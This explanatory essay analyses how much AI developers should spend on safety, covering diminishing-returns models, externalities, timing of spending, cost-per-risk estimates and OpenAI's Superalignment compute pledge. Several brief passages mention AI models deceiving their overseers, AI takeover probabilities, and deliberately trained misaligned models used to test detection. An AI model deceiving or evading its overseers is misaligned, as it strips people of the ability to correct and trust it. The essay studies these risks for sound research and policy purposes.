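# Diminishing returns and the optimal level of safety spending at AI developers

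## Safety spending as an optimization problem

Safety spending is the money, staff time and computing power that an AI developer uses, and the delay it accepts, to make its systems less likely to cause harm. A developer here is a company, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, that trains frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. Its researchers and chips are limited, so a researcher studying how a model might deceive its users can't spend that time making the next model better at writing software, and a chip running safety tests can't be used for training at the same time. Economists who study safety spending therefore ask how much of it is worthwhile, given that each further improvement in safety usually takes more resources than the last.

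### What a dollar of safety buys

A developer's safety production function relates what it puts into safety work to the risk that remains. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) gives one for compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models. In its model, each developer buys compute and splits it between safety, Xs, and performance, Xp. Performance is p = B·Xp^β. Safety is s = A·Xs^α·p^(−θ), where s is the odds that the developer causes no disaster, so the probability of a safe outcome is s/(1+s). The exponent α measures how well safety scales with compute, and θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it grows more capable.

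Suppose α is 0.5 and θ is 1. Quadrupling safety compute then doubles the odds of a safe outcome, and doubling performance cancels that gain. The functional form is partly a guess, because Jensen and colleagues borrow it from the well-documented scaling of performance and acknowledge that there is far less research on how safety scales.

The marginal return is the reduction in risk from one more unit of safety effort. Returns diminish when each additional unit reduces risk by less than the one before. A reason to expect this is that sensible managers take the measures with the largest benefits first, as *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) explains for computer security.

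### The basic rule

Law and economics had a method for deciding how much to spend on safety long before the question came up for AI. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets it out for drivers, factories and anyone else whose activity can injure strangers. Let x be spending on care, p(x) the probability of an accident and h the harm it does. The best level of spending for society minimizes x + p(x)·h. Shavell assumes that p falls as x rises, but at a decreasing rate.

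To get numbers out of this, the return curve needs a definite shape. A convenient one is the exponential, in which every extra dollar removes the same proportion of whatever risk is left:

d(x) = d0·exp(−a·x)

Here d0 is the initial risk, the probability of catastrophe if the developer spends nothing on safety, and a is the effectiveness of spending. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses a slightly more general function in which part of the risk remains no matter how much anyone spends. If that part is zero, his function is the same as the one above.

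If a catastrophe costs L, the total to minimize is x + d(x)·L. One more dollar of spending adds a dollar to the first term and takes a·d0·L·exp(−a·x) dollars off the second. As long as the saving exceeds a dollar, spending more lowers the total. Past the point where the saving drops below a dollar, spending more raises it. The minimum therefore lies where

a·d0·L·exp(−a·x) = 1

and solving for x gives x* = ln(a·d0·L)/a. The probability of catastrophe that remains after this spending, the residual risk, is 1/(a·L).

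Suppose, with invented numbers, that the initial risk d0 is 1%, a catastrophe's cost L is $10 trillion, and a is 0.5 per $1 billion, so that each billion spent removes about 39% of the remaining risk. Then a·d0·L is 50. Dividing its natural logarithm, 3.91, by 0.5 gives optimal spending of about $7.8 billion, which leaves a risk of 0.02%.

| Safety spending | Remaining risk | Expected loss | Spending plus expected loss |
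|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1% | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| $1 billion | 0.61% | $60.7 billion | $61.7 billion |
| $2 billion | 0.37% | $36.8 billion | $38.8 billion |
| $4 billion | 0.14% | $13.5 billion | $17.5 billion |
| $7.8 billion | 0.02% | $2.0 billion | $9.8 billion |
| $12 billion | 0.0025% | $0.2 billion | $12.2 billion |

The first billion dollars of safety spending cuts the expected loss by $39 billion. The eighth cuts it by $1.2 billion, which is still more than it costs, but the ninth would cut it by only $0.7 billion. For comparison, Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs were $8.95 billion in the first six months of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

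Even with $10 trillion at stake, the optimal residual risk is above zero. On an exponential curve, each halving of the risk costs the same $1.4 billion but prevents less expected loss than the one before. Going from 1% to 0.5% saves $50 billion of expected loss, while going from 0.02% to 0.01% saves $1 billion, which is less than it costs. No amount of spending brings the risk to zero. A larger L justifies more spending, so at $100 trillion the optimum is $12.4 billion and the residual risk is 0.002%. Someone who thinks the loss has no finite price will reject the calculation, and that objection can't be resolved with algebra. The calculation also treats a 1% chance of losing $10 trillion as equal to a certain loss of $100 billion, so a society that fears ruin more than a steady drain of the same average size would have to enter a larger L.

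The best level of spending can also be zero. The first dollar saves a·d0·L dollars. If that product is below one, the first dollar saves less than it costs, and with diminishing returns every later dollar saves even less. If spending in the example were a hundred times less effective, with the same initial risk and loss, the first billion would save only half a billion. In Jones's model, too, spending nothing is best when the risk is low and the technology for reducing it is ineffective. This test assumes that the first dollars reduce risk the most, so it would mislead if a small safety program achieved nothing but a large one worked.

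With zero spending in that case, the expected loss is still $100 billion. Shavell distinguishes care, which is how cautiously someone does a risky thing, from activity, which is how much of it they do. More of the activity is worthwhile only if its benefit exceeds the cost of the best care plus the harm that care fails to prevent. In the main example the two add up to $9.8 billion, so a model worth less than that to society should not be built, even with ideal precautions. Where safety spending has no effect, the model's benefit would have to exceed the full $100 billion.

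### Whose loss counts

The optimal level of safety spending depends on whose losses are counted. The social optimum is the level at which one more dollar spent on safety prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss, counting everyone's losses. The private optimum is the level that is best for the developer, counting only the losses it bears itself. The two differ because of an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the decision. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that lets its users create intimate images of people without their consent. The victims suffer psychological and social harm that the developer does not bear.

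The externality changes only the loss term, L, in the formula. *Investing in Cybersecurity* replaces the firm's private loss from a breach with the social loss, which is the private loss plus the loss to others. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), which models firms that deploy AI systems exposed to cyberattack, makes the same substitution. If every dollar a firm loses in a breach comes with e dollars of loss to outsiders, a planner acts as the firm would if its losses were 1 + e times as large. The planner may therefore choose not to deploy at all in cases where the firm would.

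Since the residual risk at the optimum is 1/(a·L), a developer that counts only a tenth of the loss will accept ten times the risk (0.2% in the example). International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that Anthropic has told investors a catastrophic incident might do more damage than it could insure, so the gap could be much wider.

A developer's fear for its own survival may not make it careful enough. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two developers that would each lose an amount D in the same catastrophe. A developer that counts its own D in full, and deploys only when the expected payoff covers it, still deploys too early, because the pair would lose 2D. The model leaves out the rest of the population, whose losses would make the socially acceptable time to deploy even later.

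### What counts as safety spending

The x in the formula stands for several kinds of expense. One is research on making models behave as their developers intend, or on finding out why they produce what they produce. Another is testing, including red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a model to find its weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues also describe safeguards that operate once a model is in use, such as continuous monitoring and the vetting of users. Security against theft of the model itself is a further expense. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that developers' safety policies commonly include protection of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), capability thresholds, limits on dangerous uses and conditions for halting deployment. Twelve companies had published such policies by December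 2025, according to the same report.

Delay is also a safety cost, although it does not appear as an expense in the research budget or anywhere else. A developer that holds a model back for more tests gives up revenue and, as Bengio and colleagues point out, risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic put off training a powerful new model over security concerns. The company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about $2.7 billion a month. If a delay cost it even a tenth of that, it would lose about $270 million a month, which is a large amount to spend on safety.

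People disagree about where safety work ends and ordinary product development begins, so two honest estimates of the same company's safety spending could easily differ. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University found no accepted definition of AI safety research and had to write its own. Its deliberately broad definition covers robustness to hostile inputs, explainability, unwanted bias, alignment with human intentions and the monitoring of deployed systems. It usually excludes general improvements in accuracy and most work on privacy-preserving machine learning. The topics ETO names do not include the security of model weights, which is prominent in the developers' own policies.

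Safety spending is hard to separate from ordinary product spending, partly for technical reasons. *Safetywashing* (2024) compares scores on safety benchmarks, the standard tests meant to measure safe behavior, with general capability across dozens of chat models. Many of the safety scores rose along with capability, so a developer could improve them by building a bigger model, which it wanted to do anyway. There are also commercial reasons. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, counts as safety investment the extra data and training that stop a chatbot from being toxic or giving unqualified advice, but a travel agency with a chatbot on its website would pay for that out of self-interest. Tsoy's economic model leaves out catastrophic risks, so a dollar that counts as safety spending there may do little to change d(x) in the formula.

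Simple counts of publications have the same problems. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to sort the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers into safety, capabilities and other. It found that Anthropic's safety share fell over time, but acknowledges that the cause could be product teams writing more posts rather than a real shift of effort. The method also gives a short post the same weight as a year of research.

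The boundary between safety and capability work matters for the optimization because, if a developer books capability work as safety, x looks large while the risk hardly changes. That work may even raise the risk if more capable systems are harder to make safe, as they are in Jensen and colleagues' model whenever θ is above zero.

### Initial risk, returns and the loss that counts

Once everyone agrees on what x includes, the answer depends on three quantities: the initial risk, the return curve and the loss that the decision-maker counts. *Investing in Cybersecurity* tells firms to estimate similar quantities, which it calls vulnerability, productivity of investment and value of the information at stake. A firm that guards customer records can consult past breaches, but there is no such record of AI catastrophes. Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists cannot yet give robust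 numerical assurances that a system will avoid specific harmful behaviors. METR noted in 2025 that there was no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable, which suggests that developers do not derive their residual risk from a calculation like this one.

Errors in the three quantities affect the optimal spending unequally. It depends only logarithmically on the initial risk and the loss. In the example, a tenfold error in either moves the optimum by $4.6 billion, provided that some spending is still worthwhile. That is a lot of money, but the error is modest given how poorly the initial risk and the loss are known.

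As safety spending becomes less effective, the optimum first rises and then falls to zero. If spending is ten times more effective than in the example, the optimum drops to $1.2 billion, because a small amount achieves nearly all the possible risk reduction. If it is ten times less effective, the optimum rises to $32 billion, and if it is a hundred times less effective, the optimum is zero. A developer that learned only that its safety work was less effective than it had believed would therefore not know whether to spend more or to stop. Between the last two cases, the optimum peaks at about $37 billion, or 37% of the initial expected loss of $100 billion. This share matches a limit proved by the economists Gordon and Loeb, whose model appears in *Investing in Cybersecurity*. They showed that for two broad classes of return curve, the optimum never exceeds 1/e, roughly 37%, of the expected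 loss. Other researchers have since constructed curves for which the optimum exceeds this limit.

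## How fast the returns to safety research fall

The exponential curve in the worked example is easy to calculate with, but nobody has observed safety research following it. Return curves for research are hard to estimate because researchers don't know beforehand how much work an answer will take. Owen Cotton-Barratt addressed this difficulty in a 2014 series of essays for the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He had no data on AI safety, so he asked what curve someone should expect if they have little idea how hard a problem is. His examples ranged from nuclear fusion to describing human values concretely.

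### Logarithmic returns

Suppose a problem is solved once total spending on it reaches some fixed amount D, and spending less than D achieves nothing. For a funder who doesn't know D, the expected benefit rises smoothly with spending instead of jumping at D, because each extra dollar slightly raises the chance that the total has reached D. Cotton-Barratt considers funders who are unsure even of D's order of magnitude. As a rough test, there should be no amount X for which they think D has more than a 30% chance of lying between X and 10X.

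He approximates this ignorance by spreading the probability evenly over orders of magnitude, from the lowest plausible difficulty, Dmin, to the highest, Dmax. The chance of success by the time total spending reaches z is then

P(z) = ln(z/Dmin) / ln(Dmax/Dmin)

With a lower limit (Dmin) of $1 million and an upper limit (Dmax) of $10 billion, spending can rise tenfold four times, and each tenfold increase adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success. The increase from $1 million to $10 million costs $9 million, while the increase from $10 million to $100 million costs $90 million. The marginal return is 1/(z·w), where z is the amount already spent and w is ln(Dmax/Dmin), about 9.2 here. An extra million dollars therefore adds about 1.1 percentage points to the chance of success after $10 million has been spent, and 0.11 points after $100 million.

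If the first $100 million has produced no solution, the lower half of the range is ruled out, and the next million has a 0.22% chance of success instead of 0.11%. In an alternative model, which uses a Pareto distribution (a standard distribution with a long tail), the next unit of spending has a chance of α/z, where α sets the thickness of the tail. Both models contain the factor 1/z, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on which one is used.

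Under logarithmic returns, even a large error about how hard a problem is has a fairly small effect on the estimated value of research. In a later essay, Cotton-Barratt estimates that fusion research yields $22 of benefit per dollar, assuming annual spending of $5 billion, an annual benefit of $1 trillion and a 50% chance of success by the time spending has grown a hundredfold. If a 50% chance of success required a ten-thousandfold increase instead, the estimate would still be $11.

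*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) starts with a problem that has a 10% chance of being solved when resources double. A problem ten times less tractable would need about a thousand times the resources to have the same chance, and one ten times more tractable would almost certainly be solved by a single doubling. Few problems that anyone seriously considers fall outside this range. The essay makes an exception for problems that nobody knows how to approach, such as teleportation, and some people put AI safety in that group. A comment under the essay quotes Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on AI risk since the 2000s, as saying that MIRI saw no promising approach to the core problem.

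### From one problem to a field

AI safety consists of many problems, and progress on some of them is useful before the rest are solved. Cotton-Barratt extends the argument to whole fields by assuming that the problems' difficulties are spread smoothly over several orders of magnitude and that harder problems are not, on average, more valuable. Each tenfold range of difficulty then contains about as many problems as the range below it, and solving them brings about the same total benefit but costs ten times as much.

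Returns are still roughly logarithmic even if researchers choose their problems badly. In one of his spreadsheet models, they work in parallel on 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before. If returns were exactly logarithmic, the marginal return after 1,000 units of effort would be a fifth of what it was after 200. In the spreadsheet it was about a quarter. Logarithmic returns would also halve the marginal return between 1,000 and 2,000 units, but it fell only by a factor of 1.4. With 200 problems, covering a wider range of difficulty, it fell by a factor of 1.9.

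The assumption most likely to fail for AI safety is that no single problem is worth far more than the others. If most of the risk comes from, say, models that deceive the people who oversee them, solving fifty easier problems will hardly reduce it. Cotton-Barratt recommends using the single-problem model for such fields instead.

Some historical evidence supports the logarithmic pattern. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a steady rate while the resources devoted to science grow exponentially, which is what logarithmic returns would produce. Cotton-Barratt adds that the number of new drugs approved in the United States each year has also stayed roughly constant while research budgets have grown exponentially. But stricter regulation could produce the same trend in drug approvals, and he acknowledges that running out of easy discoveries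 may not fully explain it.

In a study that Cotton-Barratt also cites, Roland Wagner-Döbler compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with the total number of contributors. He found a logarithmic relation in mature fields but a square-root relation in new ones. If output grows with the square root of effort, a tenfold increase in total effort cuts the marginal return to about a third of its previous level, compared with a tenth under a logarithmic relation. The number of first-rate contributors is an uncertain proxy for progress, but if AI safety is still a new field, the logarithmic curve may understate the return on the next dollar.

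### Where returns rise first

All these curves are steepest at the start, but when research needs a large minimum investment, returns stay near zero until that investment is made. Cotton-Barratt describes a task with a routine part that takes 1,000 units of work and a second part of unknown difficulty. The chance of success stays at zero until the first 1,000 units are done. A comment under the tractability essay gives COVID-19 vaccines as an example: going from $1 million to $2 million would have made no appreciable difference, since neither sum could pay for distribution to billions of people, but going from $100 billion to $200 billion would have.

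New fields can have the same problem for a different reason. Another commenter looked for ways to fund adaptation to extreme heat but could not find any organization working on it. Someone would first have had to pay to set up such organizations.

Fixed costs can mislead a developer that tries a small program before committing to a large one. Suppose that in the exponential example the first $2 billion goes to equipment and training and reduces no risk, and further spending then reduces risk along the same curve as before. The best budget is then $9.8 billion, which is still well worth spending because the total of spending and expected loss falls from $100 billion to $11.8 billion. But a developer that spent $1 billion as a trial would see no reduction in risk and might well stop.

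### The shape of the curve

Keep the stakes of the earlier example, an initial risk of 1% and a loss of $10 trillion, and replace the exponential with a power law:

d(x) = d0/(1 + x)

where x is in billions of dollars. The total to minimize, also in billions, is x + 100/(1 + x). One more billion saves about 100/(1 + x)² billion, which equals its cost when x is 9. The best budget is therefore $9 billion, and it leaves a risk of 0.1%. The developer spends slightly more than on the exponential curve and ends up with five times the risk.

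We can do the same calculation for a logarithmic curve. We assume that the cost of solving the problem is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude from $1 million to $1 trillion, that a solution removes the whole 1% risk, and that the developer fixes its budget in advance.

| Return curve | Best spending | Risk left | Best spending if the loss is $100 trillion | Risk left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
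| Exponential | $7.8 billion | 0.02% | $12.4 billion | 0.002% |
| Power law | $9 billion | 0.1% | $30.6 billion | 0.03% |
| Logarithmic | $7.2 billion | 0.36% | $72 billion | 0.19% |

At a loss of $10 trillion, the three optimal budgets are similar, but the remaining risks differ by a factor of 18. At $100 trillion, the budgets also differ widely. A tenfold error in estimating the loss changes the optimal budget by $4.6 billion on the exponential curve and by $65 billion on the logarithmic one.

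A developer couldn't tell from early experience which curve it is on. After $1 billion of spending, the power law and the logarithmic curve both leave a risk of 0.5%, and the exponential leaves 0.61%. Nobody can measure the probability of an AI catastrophe finely enough to see that difference. After $10 billion, the risk is 0.09% under the power law, 0.33% under the logarithmic curve and 0.007% under the exponential.

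### Safety needs that grow with capability

The curves so far describe a fixed danger, but the systems that need to be made safe keep changing. A safety tax function accounts for this by giving the safety effort needed at each level of capability. The safety tax is the ratio of safety effort to the effort spent on building capabilities, with both measured in dollars or researcher-months. If building a system's capabilities has taken $10 billion and making it safe takes another $1 billion, the tax is 10%.

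Some safety problems need solving only once. Once engineers have an error-correcting code, they can use it on every later communication line with almost no extra work, so the required effort levels off. In computer security, however, each advance in the underlying systems creates new openings for attackers, so the required effort keeps climbing. Most technologies probably require both solving a large problem once and doing a smaller amount of work indefinitely.

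On log-log axes, where each step along either axis multiplies the effort by ten, a constant safety tax is a 45-degree line, and a steeper curve means a rising tax. In the production function of Jensen and colleagues, more capable systems are harder to make safe. To hold the odds of a safe outcome constant, safety compute has to grow as performance compute raised to the power βθ/α, which is a straight line with slope βθ/α on these axes. With the earlier values of 0.5 for α and 1 for θ, the tax is constant if β is 0.5 and rises without limit if β is larger.

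There is an argument that the safety tax for AI will peak at intermediate levels of capability, which a straight line can't represent. Systems about as clever as people have few ways to cause an existential catastrophe, since they would struggle to build an independent power base or run a secret research program with enough chips. By the time there are systems far beyond human ability, researchers or earlier AI systems may have worked out a general theory of how to build trustworthy ones, which would lower the tax. The tax would be highest for mildly to moderately superintelligent systems, which are powerful enough to be dangerous and arrive before the theory is complete.

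Automation could make the middle period worse. Progress in capabilities is easier to score than progress in safety, so AI systems may learn to do capabilities research first. Each dollar of capabilities spending would then produce more progress, and safety spending would have to rise to keep up. If safety research were automated first instead, the required tax would fall. No measurements support the peak, and it depends on a judgment that early systems can't do irreversible harm.

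Safety also comes in degrees, so a fuller diagram has one curve for each level of acceptable risk. When engineers understand the danger and can make a technology safer by adding backups, the curves are close together, and a modest increase in the tax takes the technology from fairly safe to very safe. For AI, the curves may be far apart, because so little is known about how hard the problem is.

### When to spend the money

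The timing of safety spending matters as well as the amount. Unlike a solution to fusion, which would still be useful ten years late, a solution to a safety problem has to arrive before the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022) models a philanthropic funder whose deadline is the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The funder divides money between research and influence over AI developers, and invests the rest.

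In the base case, annual research spending of x adds x^0.3 to the stock of useful research, and the stock loses 3% of its value each year as methods become outdated. With an exponent of 0.3, ten times the annual budget produces about twice as much research per year. The exponent therefore penalizes spending quickly, whereas Cotton-Barratt's logarithm depends on everything spent so far. The model also allows research to become easier or harder as the stock grows, but the base case leaves this effect out because its direction was uncertain.

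Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. The probability of a good outcome rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, so returns rise before they fall. A rich funder can spend quickly to reach the steep middle of the curve, while a poorer one may do better to save first.

The Center on Long-Term Risk concluded that funders should spend between 5% and 35% of their capital each year, and estimated that they were spending 3% or less. With AGI likely by 2030, the best rate was about 35% if safety was hard and 25% if it was easy. With AGI expected around 2040, the best rate was below 10% if safety was hard and about 18% if it was easy.

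The exponent is a guess, and the paper gives it a 90% interval of 0.1 to 0.6, so a tenfold increase in the annual budget might raise output by a quarter or quadruple it. The paper suggests estimating the exponent from citations or from differences in researchers' output, but does not do so.

The economist Philip Trammell found a more basic fault in the model. Its comparison of spending before and after a "fire alarm" seemed to depend on the units of money. The fire alarm is a short period before AGI when the funder knows it is coming and can spend much of its remaining money. The model raises research spending to the power 0.3 before the alarm and 0.05 after it. If spending of $100 million a year is measured in millions, 100^0.3 is 4.0 and 100^0.05 is 1.3, so the early money buys about three times as much. If it is measured in billions, 0.1^0.3 is 0.5 and 0.1^0.05 is 0.9, so the late money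 buys more. Changing the units can't change which is better, so the comparison is meaningless.

Tristan Cook, one of the model's two authors, replied that this error does not affect the main results because they assume no spending after the alarm. He has since called the implementation "subtly problematic" and has not computed corrected results. Trammell thought the mistakes were large enough to make the numerical conclusions unreliable. He also doubted the assumption of a single funder, because other funders and the developers may change their spending in response to that funder's.

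Unlike this funder, a developer can partly choose the deadline. Bostrom (2026) studies that choice in a working paper, counting only the interests of people who exist anyway and not the value of future generations. In many of his cases, it was best to reach AGI capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, although he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. If safety research is most productive once researchers can study the dangerous system itself, a dollar spent during such a pause could buy more safety than one spent years earlier.

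### Estimates of risk removed per dollar

A few people have tried to estimate how much risk a given sum removes. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026), written some years before publication for SoGive, a charity analysis organization, estimates a cost of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point) of existential risk removed. It assumes a field of 300 to 10,000 people who cost $70,000 to $150,000 a year each, have worked for three to seven years on average, and have together reduced existential risk by between 0.01% and 2%.

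In the worked example, cutting the risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe by one basis point is worth $1 billion, so nearly every value in the range would justify spending more. But the result depends most on the field's total effect on risk, which NunoSempere estimated using his own judgment. He thought the effect was not completely insignificant but definitely below 5%, and settled on 2% as a reasonable upper limit. SoGive suspected the true effect could be larger.

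The figure is also an average over everything the field has done, while a developer needs to know the cost of the next basis point. If returns are logarithmic and total spending has grown a thousandfold since the first dollars that had any chance of working, the next basis point costs about seven times the average. An average of $200 million would then mean a marginal cost of $1.4 billion, which is too expensive in the example.

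In *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, Hazem (2026) assumed that each doubling of total research effort removes 5% of the remaining risk. Hazem, a first-year university student, took the figure from an internet forum comment that suggested 5% to 10%, and wrote that nobody had measured it. He later found that he had attributed a 0.75% probability of AI catastrophe to a forecasting group whose actual estimate was 25%, and said that other numbers were probably wrong too.

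The 5% assumption implies a much flatter curve than any in the table, with ten times the effort removing only 16% of the risk. The elasticity of risk, the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by one percent, is about 0.07, compared with 0.9 at the optimum of the power-law example. If the risk is 1% when a developer has spent $1 billion, and the loss is again $10 trillion, the best total budget is about $6.4 billion, close to the others. Increasing spending from $1 billion to that level would be justified, but it would only reduce the risk to 0.87%.

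*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives a far steeper relation. Across five levels of effort, its probability of AI takeover falls from 75% with almost no dedicated effort to 7% under the most demanding plan. These figures are one researcher's judgments, and the plans also differ in how much political will they require, so they don't show that a developer could buy the full reduction alone.

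### Gross and net returns

NunoSempere deliberately counted only the good that the safety field has done in his estimate. He was unsure whether the field's overall effect was positive, because warnings about powerful AI may have encouraged people to build it. The gross return on safety research is the risk it removes from a given system. The net return subtracts any risk the research adds by making AI more capable, bringing it to market sooner or drawing more money into the industry.

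Research that makes a model follow instructions reliably, for example, also makes the model more useful to customers. Michael Dickens, commenting on Hazem's calculation, argued that much past safety research had been harmful for this reason and that theoretical work with no immediate commercial use would have been better. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, wrote in the same discussion that the hard part is making the effect positive at all. In his view, even worthless research does harm by distracting people and giving them false hope. His objection therefore covers the whole field, including research that doesn't help to sell current models.

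A small side effect can matter a lot when the gross return is already low. Suppose that, in the exponential example, every $1 billion of safety research also adds 0.01 percentage points of risk by speeding up capabilities. This is negligible for the first billion, which removes 0.39 points, but the gross return shrinks with each billion while the side effect stays the same. The best budget falls from $7.8 billion to $6.4 billion, and the total risk left rises from 0.02% to 0.10%. Beyond $7.8 billion, further research would raise the total risk.

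Safety research can also increase risk by leading a developer to deploy a system it would otherwise have held back. Suppose a developer will release a system only if it estimates the chance of catastrophe to be below 1%, while society, which would bear most of the loss, would want the chance below 0.1%. The developer would not release a system with a 5% risk. If research lowers the risk to 0.9%, the developer releases the system, and the public faces a 0.9% risk from it instead of none. Further research that brought the risk below 0.1% would make the release acceptable to society as well. Rivals may also respond to safer technology by taking more risks.

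## OpenAI's compute pledge and the mix of compute and researchers

The return curves so far have dollars as their only input. A safety team spends those dollars on researchers and compute, and too little of one can waste the other. The best-known case is a team that OpenAI set up in 2023 to find out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team a large amount of compute, but people familiar with the team later said that it never received most of it.

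### The pledge

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team aimed to work out within four years how to get superintelligent systems to follow human intent. OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this goal. Leike wrote on Twitter that this was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

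The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work. To test their methods, the researchers would deliberately train misaligned models and check whether the methods detected them.

In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI, which disbanded the team of about 25 people and reassigned its members. Citing six anonymous sources, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It got a far smaller allocation in the company's regular budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and executives routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between these reviews. Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman.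 Another said the team had been short of compute from the start.

Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and was sometimes "struggling for compute". In his posts, collected in *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, he also described a long disagreement with the company's leaders about its core priorities. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, thanked Leike in a public post and wrote that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They emphasized testing models in development more than theories of how to make future ones safe.

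According to Tech Brew, a later investigation by The New Yorker put the team's share at about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware. How far this fell short of the pledge depends on how one interprets it. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% each year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% to 2% for three years with the bulk in the fourth. The pledge also applied only to compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, while its total compute kept growing. If the total tripled in the following year, 20% of the original amount would be 6.7% of the new total, and 5% would be 1.7%. The second figure is within The New Yorker's range if that range refers to total compute at the time.

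Starting to use the compute late could have made sense, because the plan needed most of it once the automated researcher existed. But OpenAI closed the team within a year. It had also promised the compute to the problem rather than to the team, and expected many teams to contribute, so it could in principle count work done elsewhere in the company. Because the pledge can be read in so many ways, outsiders can't check whether OpenAI kept it.

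OpenAI said that it had folded the Superalignment researchers into its broader research arm, as Holmes reported in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*. By August 2024, around half of the company's safety-focused staff had left, according to Fortune (2024). In August 2026, OpenAI said that new safety monitoring came with a compute overhead of about 20%, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026). This compute is used to monitor models while they run, so the match with the 20% pledge is a coincidence. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organizations, including METR and Apollo Research, would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Such assessments can find faults in a model, whereas the Superalignment team was meant to invent methods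 for aligning future models.

### Inputs that need each other

How far the missing chips set back the team's work depends on how well researchers can make up for them. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage had kept the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas. The team did publish experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one.

Economists describe such cases with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use it for AI research:

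F = [γ·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is research output, K is research compute, L is researchers' labor, and γ is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. As σ approaches zero, output approaches the smaller of K and L, so ten researchers with enough chips for five produce no more than five would. The formula is undefined when σ is exactly 1, and output is then K^γ·L^(1−γ). Doubling both inputs doubles output for any σ.

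A team with one unit each of compute and researchers, weighted equally, has an output of 1. If σ is 0.5, the inner exponents are −1, and doubling the researchers raises output to 1/(0.5 + 0.5/2), or about 1.33. The table shows the change in output for this and other cases.

| Elasticity of substitution | Twice the researchers | Ten times the researchers | A tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
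| Near 0 | 0% | 0% | −90% |
| 0.5 | +33% | +82% | −82% |
| 1 | +41% | +216% | −68% |
| 2 | +46% | +333% | −57% |

Whether the elasticity is 0.5 or 2 hardly matters when the number of researchers doubles. It matters a great deal for a tenfold increase, and at 0.5 no number of researchers could more than double output. The last column roughly describes a team that planned on 20% of the compute and got 2%. With equal weights, such a team loses more than half its output even if researchers and chips are good substitutes.

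A developer that adds only researchers gets less from each additional one, even though it could double its output by doubling all its inputs. These diminishing returns don't depend on how hard the research problems are. The production function of Jensen and colleagues can't represent this effect because it includes compute but not researchers.

A shortage of chips also makes hiring less worthwhile. In the example, cutting compute to a tenth reduces what one more researcher would add by 34% if the elasticity is 2, and by 97% if it is 0.5.

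### The best mix

Suppose a team has a fixed budget, a researcher costs w a year and a unit of compute costs r. Let F_L be the extra output from one more researcher and F_K the extra output from one more unit of compute. Moving a dollar from researchers to compute gives up F_L/w of output and gains F_K/r. If the gain is larger, the team should move the dollar. As it moves more of them, the return on compute falls and the return on researchers rises, until

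F_L/w = F_K/r

A team gets the most research from its budget when the last dollar spent on compute buys as much research as the last dollar spent on researchers. If one of them has a higher return on the last dollar, the team can get more research from the same budget by shifting money to it.

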